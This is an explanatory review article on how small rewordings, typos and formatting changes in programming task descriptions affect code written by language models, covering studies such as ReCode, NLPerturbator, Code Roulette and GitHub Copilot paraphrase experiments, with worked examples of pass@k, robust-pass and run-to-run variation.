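# How small rewordings of requirements change LLM-generated code, and how human developers respond to similar changes

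## What counts as a rewording and how its effect is measured

Code-generating language models turn descriptions in ordinary language into source code. Programmers use them in editors, in chat windows and as coding agents, which read files, run commands and edit a repository over many steps. Two people who want the same function rarely describe it in the same words, and a model may respond with two different programs, one of which may be wrong. Experiments on this effect have covered tools from GitHub Copilot in 2023 to coding agents in 2026. Engineers commonly believe that a human colleague would handle rewording better, but testing that belief first requires a way to distinguish a change of wording from a change of task.

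HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions that OpenAI published in 2021, includes a function that inserts a given number between neighboring items in a list. Given the list 1, 2, 3 and the number 4, it should return 1, 4, 2, 4, 3. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) edited this function's docstring (the short description inside the function) in three ways.

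| Version | Description | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "Insert a number 'delimeter' between every two consecutive elements of input list 'numbers'" | Puts the number in every gap |
| Rewording | "Put a value 'filler' between neighboring entries of the provided sequence", with the function's name changed to match | The same, apart from names |
| Surface noise | The original sentence with "delimeter" typed as "delimter" and a colon missing from the line above | The same |
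| Condition removed | "Insert a number 'delimeter' into the input list 'numbers'" | Puts the number anywhere in the list |

(The first misspelling of "delimiter" is in the benchmark itself.)

The two middle versions change words or sentence form (rewording) or add typing errors or stray formatting (surface noise), but any program that was correct for the original task is still correct. When the condition is removed, a program that adds the 4 to the end of the list satisfies the description but fails the tests. That failure comes from under-specification, because the description omits something the correct program depends on, and it would be unfair to count it as sensitivity to wording. The loss is clearer in another edited task, where the original goal is to find the smallest possible sum of an array of distinct positive integers in which no two elements add up to a given number. Without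 the words "distinct positive", there is no smallest sum, because the array may contain negative numbers of any size.

In practice, the categories are harder to separate. The shortened list request still includes its worked example, from which an attentive reader could recover the missing condition. The rewording is a little vaguer than the original ("a value" for "a number"), and Akli and colleagues class it as lexical vagueness, which is closely related to paraphrase. They used a second language model to check whether the meaning had survived, and three researchers then reviewed a sample of 100 edits by hand. The researchers agreed with the model 97 percent of the time on whether an edit had kept to its type. That is good agreement, but a few supposed rewordings may still have changed the task.

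### From a changed word to a changed program

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it knows, given the request and the text so far, and then adds one token to the text. Under greedy decoding, it always adds the most probable token. Under random sampling, it draws a token according to the probabilities, which are adjusted by a setting called temperature. Higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance, and a temperature of zero amounts to greedy decoding.

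Since each token becomes part of the input for the next, a small early difference can grow. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the probabilities at the point where two greedy answers to the same question first differed. One run gave "know" 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent, while the other gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The runs used different computing set-ups, which changed the order in which the hardware added long series of numbers, and therefore the rounding. If rounding can reverse the top two candidates, a different word in the request presumably can too.

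In the list task, a function body that starts by creating an empty list will probably continue with a loop, while one that starts with "return" has to do the whole job in a single expression, and either may be right. Most such forks are probably harmless. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that swapping a single token can redirect everything after it, but expects most of the likely swaps to change only surface features. A test in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, is consistent with that expectation. One request about the physicist Richard Feynman, answered a thousand times with greedy decoding, produced 80 different texts. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", which are both true.

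Small changes matter more in programs than in biographies. In an example from *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026), irregular capitalization in the description of a scheduling task led a model to reason differently and write a program with a different structure, even though the task's rules were unchanged.

Rewording a request can shift the model's probabilities even when the idea is the same, and forking explains only how that shift spreads. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, trace the initial shift to training. Developers train a language model mainly to predict the next word of internet text, so the model learns the statistics of word sequences. As they put it, the model is trained on language "but not on ideas", and the same idea phrased in two ways is two different inputs.

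Their formal argument treats the model as finding the output that maximises P(output | input), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output). If a task has a single right answer, the first factor should be enough to identify it. But the model estimates that factor imperfectly, so several candidates remain plausible, and the second factor favours whichever is more common in general. For example, GPT-4 decoded a simple letter-shifting cipher correctly 51 percent of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 percent when it was an unlikely one.

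Rewording changes the input and leaves the right answer where it was, and on inputs the evidence in *Embers* is more mixed. Less probable inputs roughly halved GPT-4's accuracy at encoding text in the cipher, from 21 to 11 percent, but made no significant difference when it reversed word order, translated into Pig Latin or formed acronyms. Two further experiments bear on wording and format directly:

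- GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46 percent of the time when they appeared as digits, 39 percent as lowercase words and 17 percent as words in alternating capitals. The gap between digits and lowercase words was not statistically significant; the fall with alternating capitals was.
- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both applied a linear formula more accurately after an added sentence announcing that they must "return an answer based on an input". The sentence contains no information that the rest of the prompt lacks.

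The second result is stronger evidence about rewording, because the extra sentence clearly did not make the task clearer. Both models are now old, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated the work with OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. o1 did far better overall, but it still scored higher and used fewer reasoning tokens on probable material than on improbable material. A related hazard in code is that a familiar phrase can cue a memorised solution to a different problem.

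### Scoring the programs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, in which a program is correct if it passes all of a task's unit tests, 7.7 on average. Chen and colleagues avoided comparing programs with a reference solution as text because on BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap, programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than programs equivalent to it.

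Their measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs is correct. The experimenter generates n programs for each task, counts the c that pass, and averages this quantity over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k picks fail. If three of ten programs pass, pass@1 is 3/10 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵, which gives 0.83, is biased.

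The measured effect of a rewording depends a good deal on k, the number of programs allowed per task. Codex solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval tasks with one program per task and 70.2 percent with 100. At k = 100, a task still counts as solved if a rewording makes 99 of the 100 programs fail. Pass@1 is closer to what someone experiences when they use the first program offered. Worst-case measures are stricter still and credit a task only if every edited version of it passes.

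A rewording can also change the code's text, behaviour or correctness, and a pass rate measures only correctness. The text can change without affecting behaviour, as when a loop becomes a single expression. Behaviour changes when some input produces a different output. This can happen without affecting the pass rate, because two programs can be wrong in different ways or differ only on inputs that the tests don't try. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured these changes separately by comparing programs' text, syntax trees (the grammatical structure of the code) and test outputs, including the outputs of failing programs. *Code Roulette* (2025) measures the effect of typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases through syntax-tree similarity. A low similarity score is evidence that the code changed, but it doesn't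 show whether the code still works.

### Net change, flips and chance

Even a plain pass rate can hide how much a rewording changes. Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks. After an experimenter rewords all the descriptions, 8 of those 70 fail and 6 of the other 30 pass. The score drops only 2 points, from 70 to 68, but 14 tasks have changed result, and more than a tenth of the tasks that used to pass now fail. Someone choosing between models may care mostly about the change in score, but someone with one function to write should care about how many tasks changed result.

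Neither the 2-point drop nor the 14 flips is enough to show that the rewording had an effect. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to six would occur about 79 percent of the time, so the drop is no evidence that the new wording is worse. Some of the flips would also have happened without any rewording. If a task passes with probability p on any one run, two runs of the identical prompt disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half for a task that passes half the time. A benchmark with 28 such tasks would produce 14 flips, on average, from run-to-run variation alone.

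Real benchmarks contain many tasks that a model passes on some runs and fails on others, even when the prompt is identical. In *PromptResponse*, Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026) sent each HumanEval task to GPT-4o (August 2024 release) ten times in each of five versions, for 8,200 requests in all. With the original descriptions, 75 percent of tasks passed on all ten runs, 3.7 percent passed on none, and the remaining 21 percent or so had mixed results. A researcher who ran each wording only once would mistake some of this variation for an effect of rewording.

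Ten runs give a more stable estimate of the pass rate. Three of the versions kept the original words but put them in a structured text format (JSON, Markdown or YAML). Their average pass rates were 90.1, 89.0 and 87.3 percent, against 88.6 percent for the original, and the gains for JSON and Markdown were not statistically significant. JSON did make the code from a prompt's ten runs more alike as text, raising the average overlap score from 0.787 to 0.842, a statistically significant difference.

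In the fifth version, the closest to a true rewording, a small Mistral AI model rewrote the docstrings to make them clearer. The pass rate fell to 74.8 percent, and the share of tasks that never passed rose from 3.7 to 18.3 percent. Run-to-run variation is unlikely to explain a gap that large. But Thureck and colleagues checked only a sample of the rewritten docstrings, so an unknown part of the drop may come from docstrings that no longer specified the same function.

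Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this variation, as Ouyang and colleagues found with ChatGPT's programs. Thinking Machines later attributed it to servers processing many users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the rounding, so an experimenter who uses a model over the internet cannot hold everything fixed.

Coding agents vary more visibly, since every command they run affects what they do next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix a real issue in a code repository. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. One agent at temperature zero solved 19.8 percent of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2 percent in its best. Runs often diverged within the first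 few percent of their tokens.

Task results can also flip without any rewording. *WatchPoint* (Yang, Yang and Liu, 2026) compared two identically configured first attempts at web development tasks at temperature zero. The overall score moved by 1.6 points, but 113 of 980 tasks (11.5 percent) flipped, close to the 14 percent in the invented example. This figure probably overstates the variation in isolated tasks, because each web project is a chain in which one early failure blocks everything after it.

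Repeated runs are therefore needed to distinguish the effect of a rewording from the variation between runs of the same prompt. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36.

*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) edits code, but its design would also suit rewording well. The agent attempts each task 20 times in its original form and once in each of 20 differently edited forms. Comparing the two pass rates separates the effect of editing from run-to-run variation, and using 20 different edits keeps one unlucky variant from deciding the result. The result for any single task is still imprecise. With pass rates near one half, the difference between them has a margin of error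 of about 30 percentage points in either direction, so conclusions have to rest on averages over many tasks.

### Why people are harder to test

Thureck and colleagues opened a new chat for every request. They liken this to a user study in which each participant sees only one condition, so the order of conditions cannot matter. The model has a large advantage over human participants here, because the same model can be tested on every wording without memory of the others. A programmer who has already filled the gaps in a list would remember the task when given a reworded version, so the second attempt would measure memory at least as much as wording.

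Researchers therefore have two options. They can give the two wordings to different people and compare group averages, but the groups will also differ in skill. Or they can give each person some tasks in one wording and other tasks in the other, which evens out skill only if the tasks are balanced for difficulty. Neither design can show a flip in the sense used for models, because no person produces both results for the same task. Researchers also can't repeat the ten identical runs with a person, so they can't measure how often the same programmer, given the same description afresh, would have got it wrong anyway. Collecting enough attempts is also harder with people. Thirty programmers supply thirty attempts at a task, while GPT-4o, at the pace of the *PromptResponse* experiment, needed about 45 seconds to produce as many.

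## GitHub Copilot given two descriptions of the same method

The first large test of rewording on a tool that programmers used in their daily work dates from 2023. GitHub Copilot was then a plug-in for code editors that completed a function after a programmer wrote a comment and the first line. In *Exploring the Usage of Pre-trained Models for Code-Related Tasks*, Mastropaolo (2024) describes how he and his colleagues used it to generate 892 Java methods (functions that belong to a class), with at least two descriptions of each. GitHub has long since replaced that version of Copilot, so the comparison between descriptions is more useful today than the pass rates, which are no guide to current tools.

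The team started from 1,401 open-source Java projects with at least 300 commits, 50 contributors and 25 stars, thresholds meant to exclude toy projects. They kept projects that compiled and came with tests, then selected methods whose tests ran at least 75 percent of the statements. The original description of each method was the first sentence of the developers' comment above it, which had to be at least ten tokens long. This left 892 methods from 33 projects.

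The researchers then paraphrased each description in up to three ways. Four of them divided up the methods and reworded the descriptions by hand. PEGASUS, a language model built for summarizing and later adapted to paraphrasing, produced a second version, and a translation service produced a third by translating the description into French and back. Two researchers independently judged whether each machine paraphrase kept the original meaning, and a third settled their disagreements, which arose in 12 percent of cases for PEGASUS and 17 percent for translation. They accepted 666 PEGASUS paraphrases and 688 translations. PEGASUS had changed the meaning of 225 descriptions, a quarter of the total, so experiments that use machine paraphrases without checking them may be unreliable.

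The handwritten paraphrases were checked less rigorously. One person wrote each paraphrase while able to see the method's code. Someone who can see the code may unknowingly add a detail that the original comment lacked.

A script then opened each file in the editor, emptied the method, swapped in one of the descriptions, placed the cursor between the braces and waited up to 20 seconds for Copilot's suggestion. The rest of the file stayed in place, so the description was only part of Copilot's input. Removing the code below the method made little difference to the findings.

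### How often the code changed, and how often the result did

Copilot wrote different code for 408 of the 892 handwritten paraphrases, or 46 percent. The rates were similar for machine paraphrases, at 327 of 666 for PEGASUS (49 percent) and 328 of 688 for translation (48 percent). When a handwritten paraphrase changed the code, turning one version into the other typically meant changing about 30 percent of its tokens.

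The test results moved much less.

| Outcome | Original description | Handwritten paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 112 | 122 |
| Failed at least one test | 652 | 644 |
| Invalid code | 96 | 99 |
| No code offered | 32 | 27 |

Ninety-eight methods passed with both descriptions, 14 only with the original and 24 only with the paraphrase. Rewording therefore changed the result for 38 methods, or 4 percent of all those tested. Mastropaolo reports about 28 percent because he counts only the 136 methods that passed with at least one description. Of the 112 methods that passed with the original description, one in eight failed with the paraphrase. The paraphrases did slightly better overall, but chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 24 to 14 about 14 percent of the time.

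Different code is not necessarily wrong code. One method in the sample, from a chemistry library, removes an item called `col` from a list of listeners (objects waiting for news of a change). The developers' version and Copilot's both stop at once if there is no list. The developers then wrote:

```java
List<IChemObjectListener> listeners = lazyChemObjectListeners();
if (listeners.contains(col)) {
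    listeners.remove(col);
}
```

Copilot, working from the original description, wrote:

```java
lazyChemObjectListeners().remove(col);
```

Java's `remove` does nothing when the item is missing, so the developers' extra check has no effect and the two versions behave identically. But they score only 0.45 on CodeBLEU, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines overlap in wording, syntax and data flow.

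At most 98 of the 408 changes were harmless in this way, affecting methods that passed both times. Another 38 flipped the result, so at least 272 replaced one unusable answer with another. Copilot failed most of these methods with either description, so there were few correct answers that rewording could break.

The larger weakness is that the team submitted each description only once in each setting, so we don't know how often Copilot's code would have changed with no rewording at all. Such run-to-run variation seems to account for part of the 46 percent, since translation altered far fewer words than PEGASUS or the researchers did, yet the code changed about as often. However, any edit, however slight, may also have been enough to change the code. Chance could even account for all 38 flips. If Copilot got 76 methods right half the time, they would produce 38 flips on average, and 76 methods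 is less than a tenth of the sample. This is plausible because GPT-4o later had mixed results on about a fifth of HumanEval tasks, although Copilot may have been steadier.

A follow-up on Copilot dealt better with chance by using a great many prompts. Fagadau, Mariani and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Prompt Influence on Automated Method Generation*, took 100 methods from the earlier data and 100 exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming problems. They varied eight features of each description in every applicable combination, which came to 124,800 prompts. Three of the features were matters of sentence form:

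- a command ("return true if") or a statement ("the function returns true if");
- active or passive voice;
- present or future tense.

None of the three had a statistically significant effect on whether the code passed its tests. Tense in the short GitHub comments came closest, with the present tense doing slightly better (p = 0.1). Adding worked examples to the LeetCode descriptions helped significantly, as did adding a summary of the method's purpose.

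Each of those comparisons averages over thousands of prompts, so run-to-run variation should largely cancel out. But changes from pass to fail would also cancel out changes from fail to pass, and only 12 percent of the programs passed. The result is good evidence against a general advantage for one sentence form, but it doesn't show how often an individual programmer would gain or lose by switching.

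The same experiment contains a clear case of a changed description changing the code. For a method called `defineLigand`, Copilot checked whether its input was missing only when the description mentioned that possibility:

| Description | Code |
|---|---|
| Leaves out the case of a missing input | No check |
| Mentions the case of a missing input | Adds a check |

The second description carries more information, so Copilot was right to respond to it.

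### Increasing the distance between prompts

Both Copilot experiments compare fixed versions of a description. Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Variability Effects On LLM Code Generation*, a study also known as *Code Roulette*, instead edited prompts by degrees and tracked how far the code moved. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Send the unedited prompt to a model and keep the programs as references.
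2. Edit a set share of the prompt, starting at zero and rising in steps to the whole of it, and collect new programs at each step.
3. Score the similarity of every new program to every reference.
4. Average the scores at each step, which gives a curve.

They repeated every request five times at temperature zero. The start of the curve, for the unedited prompt, therefore measures run-to-run variation, and any further fall comes from editing. The Copilot experiment has no such baseline.

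For the scores they used a measure called TSED, which Song, Lothritz and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*, proposed. It compares programs' syntax trees, in which an "if" statement, for example, branches into its condition and the commands that depend on it. As *OpenClassGen* (2025) sets out the formula,

TSED = 1 − Δ(T₁, T₂) / max(|T₁|, |T₂|)

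where Δ is the smallest total cost of inserting, deleting and renaming nodes that turns tree T₁ into tree T₂, and |T| is the number of nodes in a tree. If each edit costs 1, two trees of 40 and 50 nodes that are ten edits apart score 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. Identical trees score 1.

Paleyes and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have since surpassed. With unedited prompts, GPT-4o mini and Gemini scored about 0.9, while the scores of Claude and Llama varied more.

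| Edit | How it works | Similarity as editing increases |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Replaces a share of the characters with others, chosen by their distance on the keyboard | Falls fast until 60 percent of characters have changed, then levels off near 0.3 |
| Synonyms | Replaces a share of the words, using the dictionary database WordNet | Drops sharply at 10 percent, then drifts down to just under 0.5 for Claude and GPT-4o mini; Gemini never falls below 0.6 |
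| Paraphrases | Gemini rewrites the prompt; the results fall into three bands by their overlap with the original wording | Drops noticeably at the mildest band, then declines slowly |

Paleyes and colleagues conclude that models cope much better with synonyms and paraphrases than with typing errors. Their curves show this, but the horizontal scales count different things, words in one case and characters in the other. Changing 10 percent of words leaves nine in ten untouched, while changing 10 percent of characters damages about four in ten five-letter words. When 60 percent of characters are changed, only one such word in a hundred survives. People don't make typing errors at that rate, and a model's output from such a prompt is mostly guesswork. The floor of 0.3 is probably close to the score for two unrelated programs.

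The early part of the synonym and paraphrase curves better shows the effect of ordinary rewording. Most of the loss comes with the first small edit, and further edits add little. That fits the Copilot result, where light and heavy paraphrasing changed the code about equally often.

The kind of task also mattered a good deal. The code changed least on well-known LeetCode problems, which were probably in the models' training data, presumably because a few surviving words were enough to identify the problem. On 20 problems published in March 2025, similarity fell below 0.5 only after half the prompt had changed. On 22 open-ended tasks the researchers wrote, it fell below 0.5 after just 10 percent had changed. But similarity on those tasks started at 0.7, because the models produced noticeably different programs even for identical prompts. Tasks with many acceptable solutions leave more room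 for the code to vary, both between runs of the same prompt and when the prompt changes.

Copilot's training data probably included some of the projects in the 2023 experiment, which may also have made its output less sensitive to rewording. If Copilot had been reproducing memorized code, the developers' original comment should have worked best as a prompt, but the paraphrases did no worse. However, the surrounding file may have been enough for Copilot to reproduce a method regardless of how the description was worded.

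Paleyes and colleagues also tested separately how a user's background affects the code. A language model played four users: a junior software engineer, a principal engineer, an astrophysicist and an English teacher who had never programmed. Each character rewrote three short requests, such as "Write code to make a calculator", and the researchers gave one sampled version of each to ChatGPT and Claude.

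The teacher tended to describe what a user would see, in phrases such as "a program that mimics a basic calculator". Claude answered the teacher's calculator request with simple loops and conditions, but wrote classes or a whole application for the engineers' requests. In the most extreme case, the teacher asked for "the computer to write up a set of financial reports", and ChatGPT replied with instructions for sending in the data instead of a program.

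These differences are larger than any in the curves, but they are weak evidence about the effect of wording. The characters were told to add any details they thought relevant, and the principal engineer's prompts mentioned large datasets and cloud deployment. A model that builds something bigger in response is following a different requirement. The researchers also used one prompt per character and task, and judged the code by reading it. They recommend repeating the test with real people.

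### Whether similar code behaves alike

Paleyes and colleagues deliberately left out correctness, which matters because similar code does not reliably behave alike. In the Copilot data, methods that passed the tests tended to be more similar to the developers' own method, with a median CodeBLEU of about 0.80, compared with 0.40 for those that failed. The two groups overlapped considerably, though, with a quarter of the passing methods scoring below 0.50 and a quarter of the failing ones scoring above roughly 0.60.

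Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, tested the link more directly, with TSED among their similarity measures. They studied whether models reproduce the logic of programs from their training data in altered form. An AI agent ran each original function and a model's version of it on about ten inputs and recorded how often all observable behavior matched, including return values, errors and files written. No similarity measure had a correlation above 0.53 with this match rate, where 1 is perfect. This is partly because the match rate was zero for 82 percent of the pairs, which limits how strong any correlation can be. The study also compared a model's code with a function from its training data, and two programs generated from reworded prompts may be easier to compare. Even so, text comparison missed 92 percent of the functions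 that behaved alike, and 67 percent of those it flagged as near copies behaved differently.

Running the code can also miss differences. For another method from the chemistry library, which shifts a molecule's two-dimensional coordinates so that none is negative, Copilot wrote a version that also moved the three-dimensional ones. It passed every test because none checked the three-dimensional coordinates. Programs that produce the same outputs may also do so in different ways, and *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) found that execution-based measures could not detect this difference. Paleyes and colleagues defend their choice of measure on similar grounds, arguing that people have to understand, debug and maintain the code they receive, and that an unfamiliar structure makes this harder even when the code works. By that reasoning, a fall in TSED is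 a real drawback of rewording.

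## Systematic edits to short programming tasks

The Copilot experiments tried a few kinds of rewording on one product, while other researchers have built tools that apply many kinds of edit to a whole benchmark, run the generated programs and score the results. *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave a model credit for a task only if it succeeded on every edited version. *NLPerturbator* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how far the average score fell under edits that programmers consider realistic. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) searched for the smallest edit that changes what the generated program does.

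| Measure | Edited versions of each task | What counts against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Up to 38 versions of the docstring | A single failure on any of them |
| Average | One version for each of 21 types of edit | A lower share of correct programs |
| Smallest edit | Rewordings in order, most similar first | The first program that behaves differently from the original one |

The same edits can make a model look fragile by the worst-case count and steady by the average. The models in all three studies date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date, but the measures are still in use. The task descriptions are also short, averaging 47 words in HumanEval and 18 in the part of MBPP (a benchmark of simple Python problems) that Chen and colleagues used. This may exaggerate how much any one word matters.

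### Credit only for surviving every edit

ReCode edits four parts of a prompt:

- the docstring, with typing errors, stray capitals and spaces, synonyms, changes of tense, or translation into German and back;
- the function's name, for example from `remove_lowercase` to `removeLowercase`;
- the syntax of a half-written function, for example by turning a `for` loop into an equivalent `while` loop;
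- the format of that code, for example by adding blank lines.

Only the docstring edits change the wording of the requirement. For the syntax and format edits, Wang and colleagues first added half of the reference solution to the prompt, so pass rates on those tests start higher. The edits are mostly random and don't depend on the model's answers, whereas an adversarial attack searches for the wording that causes the most failures.

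Their main measure, robust pass, extends pass@k. The model writes n programs for each of s edited versions of a task. Line up the first program from every version, then the second from every version, and so on, which gives n rounds. A round succeeds only if all s of its programs pass. If r rounds succeed, the task scores

robust pass = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Wang and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding with one program per version. In that case robust pass is simply the share of tasks that pass in every version. Two further measures bring in the result for the original description:

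robust drop = (pass@k − robust pass) / pass@k

robust relative = (tasks that passed but now fail at least once + tasks that failed but now pass at least once) / all tasks

The last formula is again for one program per version.

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 tasks, and is then tested on five edited versions of each description. Each edit causes four passing tasks to fail and four failing tasks to pass, with a different eight tasks each time. The model still scores 70 on all five edited benchmarks, so the average effect of editing is zero. But 20 of the 70 tasks it originally passed have now failed at least once, so robust pass is 50 percent and robust drop is 20/70, or 29 percent. Another 20 tasks that originally failed have passed at least once, so 40 of the 100 tasks have changed result and robust relative is 40 percent. The worst-case score fell even though no wording was worse than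 any other, because each new version was another chance to fail.

The worst-case score therefore depends heavily on the number of versions. If a task has a 90 percent chance of passing on each edited version, independently of the others, it has a 59 percent chance of passing on all of them when there are five and a 2 percent chance when there are 38. ReCode's overall docstring score requires a task to pass on 38, because seven of its ten kinds of docstring edit are random and come in five versions each, while the other three come in one. If the model had sampled its programs randomly, repeated runs of the unedited prompt would also have lowered the worst-case score, but greedy decoding should remove most of that variation.

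The best model in the study, a version of CodeGen with 16 billion parameters, passed 30.5 percent of HumanEval with the original docstrings.

| Docstring edit | Versions that must all pass | Tasks passed (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Future tense | 1 | 31.1 |
| Past tense | 1 | 30.5 |
| Changed word endings | 5 | 26.8 |
| Translation to German and back | 1 | 24.4 |
| Synonym added beside a word | 5 | 22.6 |
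| Neighboring letters swapped | 5 | 20.7 |
| Synonym in place of a word | 5 | 20.1 |
| Keyboard typing errors | 5 | 18.9 |
| Random capitals | 5 | 17.7 |
| Spaces added or removed | 5 | 17.7 |
| All of the above | 38 | 12.8 |

In the past-tense row, CodeGen passed 50 of the 164 tasks both before and after the edit, but the result changed for 12 tasks (a robust relative of 7.3 percent). Because the totals are equal, six tasks must have gone from pass to fail and six from fail to pass. As with Copilot, tense gave no general advantage.

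Across all the docstring edits, CodeGen's robust pass fell from 50 tasks to 21, a robust drop of 58 percent. The result changed under at least one edit for 58 tasks, a robust relative of 35.4 percent. If the 21 tasks that passed under every edit also passed with the original wording, as they probably did, then 29 tasks passed originally but failed with some other wording, and another 29 failed originally but passed with some other wording. The model could therefore solve about 79 tasks with at least one wording, but only 21 with every wording. Robust drop counts only the tasks lost from the original 50, and leaves out the 29 that the model solved only after an edit.

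In one failure, the rewording made the task clearer. The original MBPP task asks for a function to "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not", and InCoder, another open model of the time, solved it. Translation into German and back produced "see if all numbers differ from each other", and InCoder then returned the opposite answer, with `!=` where the correct program has `==`.

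The results for code syntax look worse but have little bearing on requirements. With half the solution in the prompt, CodeGen passed 54.9 percent of HumanEval before the syntax edits and 15.9 percent after all of them. Inserting dead code, such as a loop that runs zero times, lowered the score to 15.9 percent by itself, while none of the other five syntax edits took it below 47 percent. In one example, the useless loop is at the end of the prompt, where the model has to continue, and CodeGen added only an empty line. Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to syntax, but it seems safer to conclude only that these models coped badly with a half-finished function that contained a pointless loop.

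ReCode also had five annotators who knew Python compare 150 edited prompts with the originals. For 90 percent of the pairs, at least three of the five judged the meaning exactly preserved. That rate is respectable for a measure that averages over edits, but bad edits have a much larger effect on the worst-case measure. If one edit in ten changes the task, a set of 38 will contain about four such edits, and a model that follows any of them faithfully loses credit for the whole task. The sample seems to have mixed docstring edits with edits to code, so the rate for docstrings alone could be higher or lower. At least some of the synonyms are wrong. ReCode's own example turns a request for words at least four characters long in a string into one for words that "equal at least 4 character long in a chain".

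### Edits that programmers find realistic

Chen and colleagues objected that many edits in earlier work would never happen in practice. Two of them reviewed 43 papers on robustness and, drawing also on their own experience, listed 25 kinds of edit. They then showed programmers and researchers an example of each and asked whether it was natural and might occur when someone uses a model to write code. They recruited participants through contacts at companies including Microsoft, Ericsson and Huawei, and excluded five who had never used a model to write code, which left 52 responses.

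Eighteen kinds of edit remained after the survey. Support ranged from 50 percent, for repeating a word and for swapping two words, to 96 percent, for using a synonym. The seven rejected kinds include scrambling letters, pasting in web addresses, and inserting a synonym beside the original word ("find discover"), which is one of ReCode's ten docstring edits. Chen and colleagues then added the three combinations that respondents suggested most often, all of which involve a keyboard error, for a total of 21 types. The survey measured which edits people find plausible, so it doesn't show how often they occur in real prompts.

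Two of the researchers then read every edited prompt and recorded whether the edit was of the intended kind and whether the result looked natural. For most types of edit, an average of 87 percent of prompts looked natural on HumanEval and 92 percent on MBPP. For synonym edits, the figures were only 21 and 41 percent. The tool took synonyms from WordNet without regard to context, and in one task about odd numbers it replaced "odd" with "queer". The researchers rewrote by hand every prompt that failed either test.

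This makes their prompts cleaner than ReCode's, although neither label is a direct rating of meaning. In both studies, the human judges only read the edited prompts, and nobody wrote programs from them. A person may agree that two descriptions specify the same function and still write it incorrectly, so these ratings can't be used as a human baseline for the models' scores.

Six open models then wrote 15 programs for each prompt. The table gives their average pass@1 for some of the edits.

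| Edit | Example | HumanEval (percent) | MBPP (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Command turned into a question | "Can you print even numbers…?" | 30.3 | 44.2 |
| Sentence rephrased | "Given a list of numbers, print the even numbers" | 30.0 | 46.4 |
| Active and passive exchanged | "are sorted" becomes "sort" | 31.7 | 45.3 |
| Synonym | "find" becomes "locate" | 31.2 | 46.3 |
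| Preposition dropped | "a function find" | 31.0 | 45.9 |
| Keyboard error | "Writr a function" | 30.1 | 45.7 |
| Space inside a word | "func tion" | 30.0 | 46.6 |
| Extra capital | "WRite" | 31.5 | 47.1 |

(The synonym row is a fresh average of the six models' scores. The averages printed in the paper, 18.3 and 27.7, don't match those scores and look like misprints.)

Over all 21 types, the average score fell by about one percentage point on each benchmark, to 30.9 and 46.2 percent, a relative loss of roughly 3 and 2 percent. The paper's abstract gives larger figures, "4.8% to 6.1% on average", but they describe only the question form. Its maximum of 21.2 percent is also for the question form, and comes from InCoder on MBPP alone. InCoder's score there fell from 19.7 to 15.6 percent, a loss of about four points that is large in relative terms because the starting score was so low.

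Chen and colleagues advise programmers to use commands rather than questions, but this advice may already have been out of date for models trained to follow instructions. WizardCoder, which had such training, lost one point on MBPP and none on HumanEval when the task was phrased as a question, the smallest loss of the six models on both benchmarks. Most of the others were trained mainly to continue existing code, where a docstring that begins "Can you" is presumably rare. That would fit the argument in *Embers of Autoregression* that models do worse on improbable inputs.

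A small edit could still break WizardCoder's code. When asked to "find whether the parity of a given number is odd", it wrote a correct function, but when the same request began with "Can you", it swapped True and False. On another task, StarCoder had to count the distinct characters in a string, ignoring case. When the docstring contained the word "it" twice in a row, StarCoder left out the conversion to lower case.

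CodeGen lost a third of its HumanEval score to synonyms in ReCode, while the six models here lost about 2 percent of theirs. The models differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but most of the gap probably comes from ReCode's test design. ReCode took its synonyms uncorrected from the same dictionary that gave "queer" for "odd", and it counted a task as solved only if the model solved it with all five sets of synonyms.

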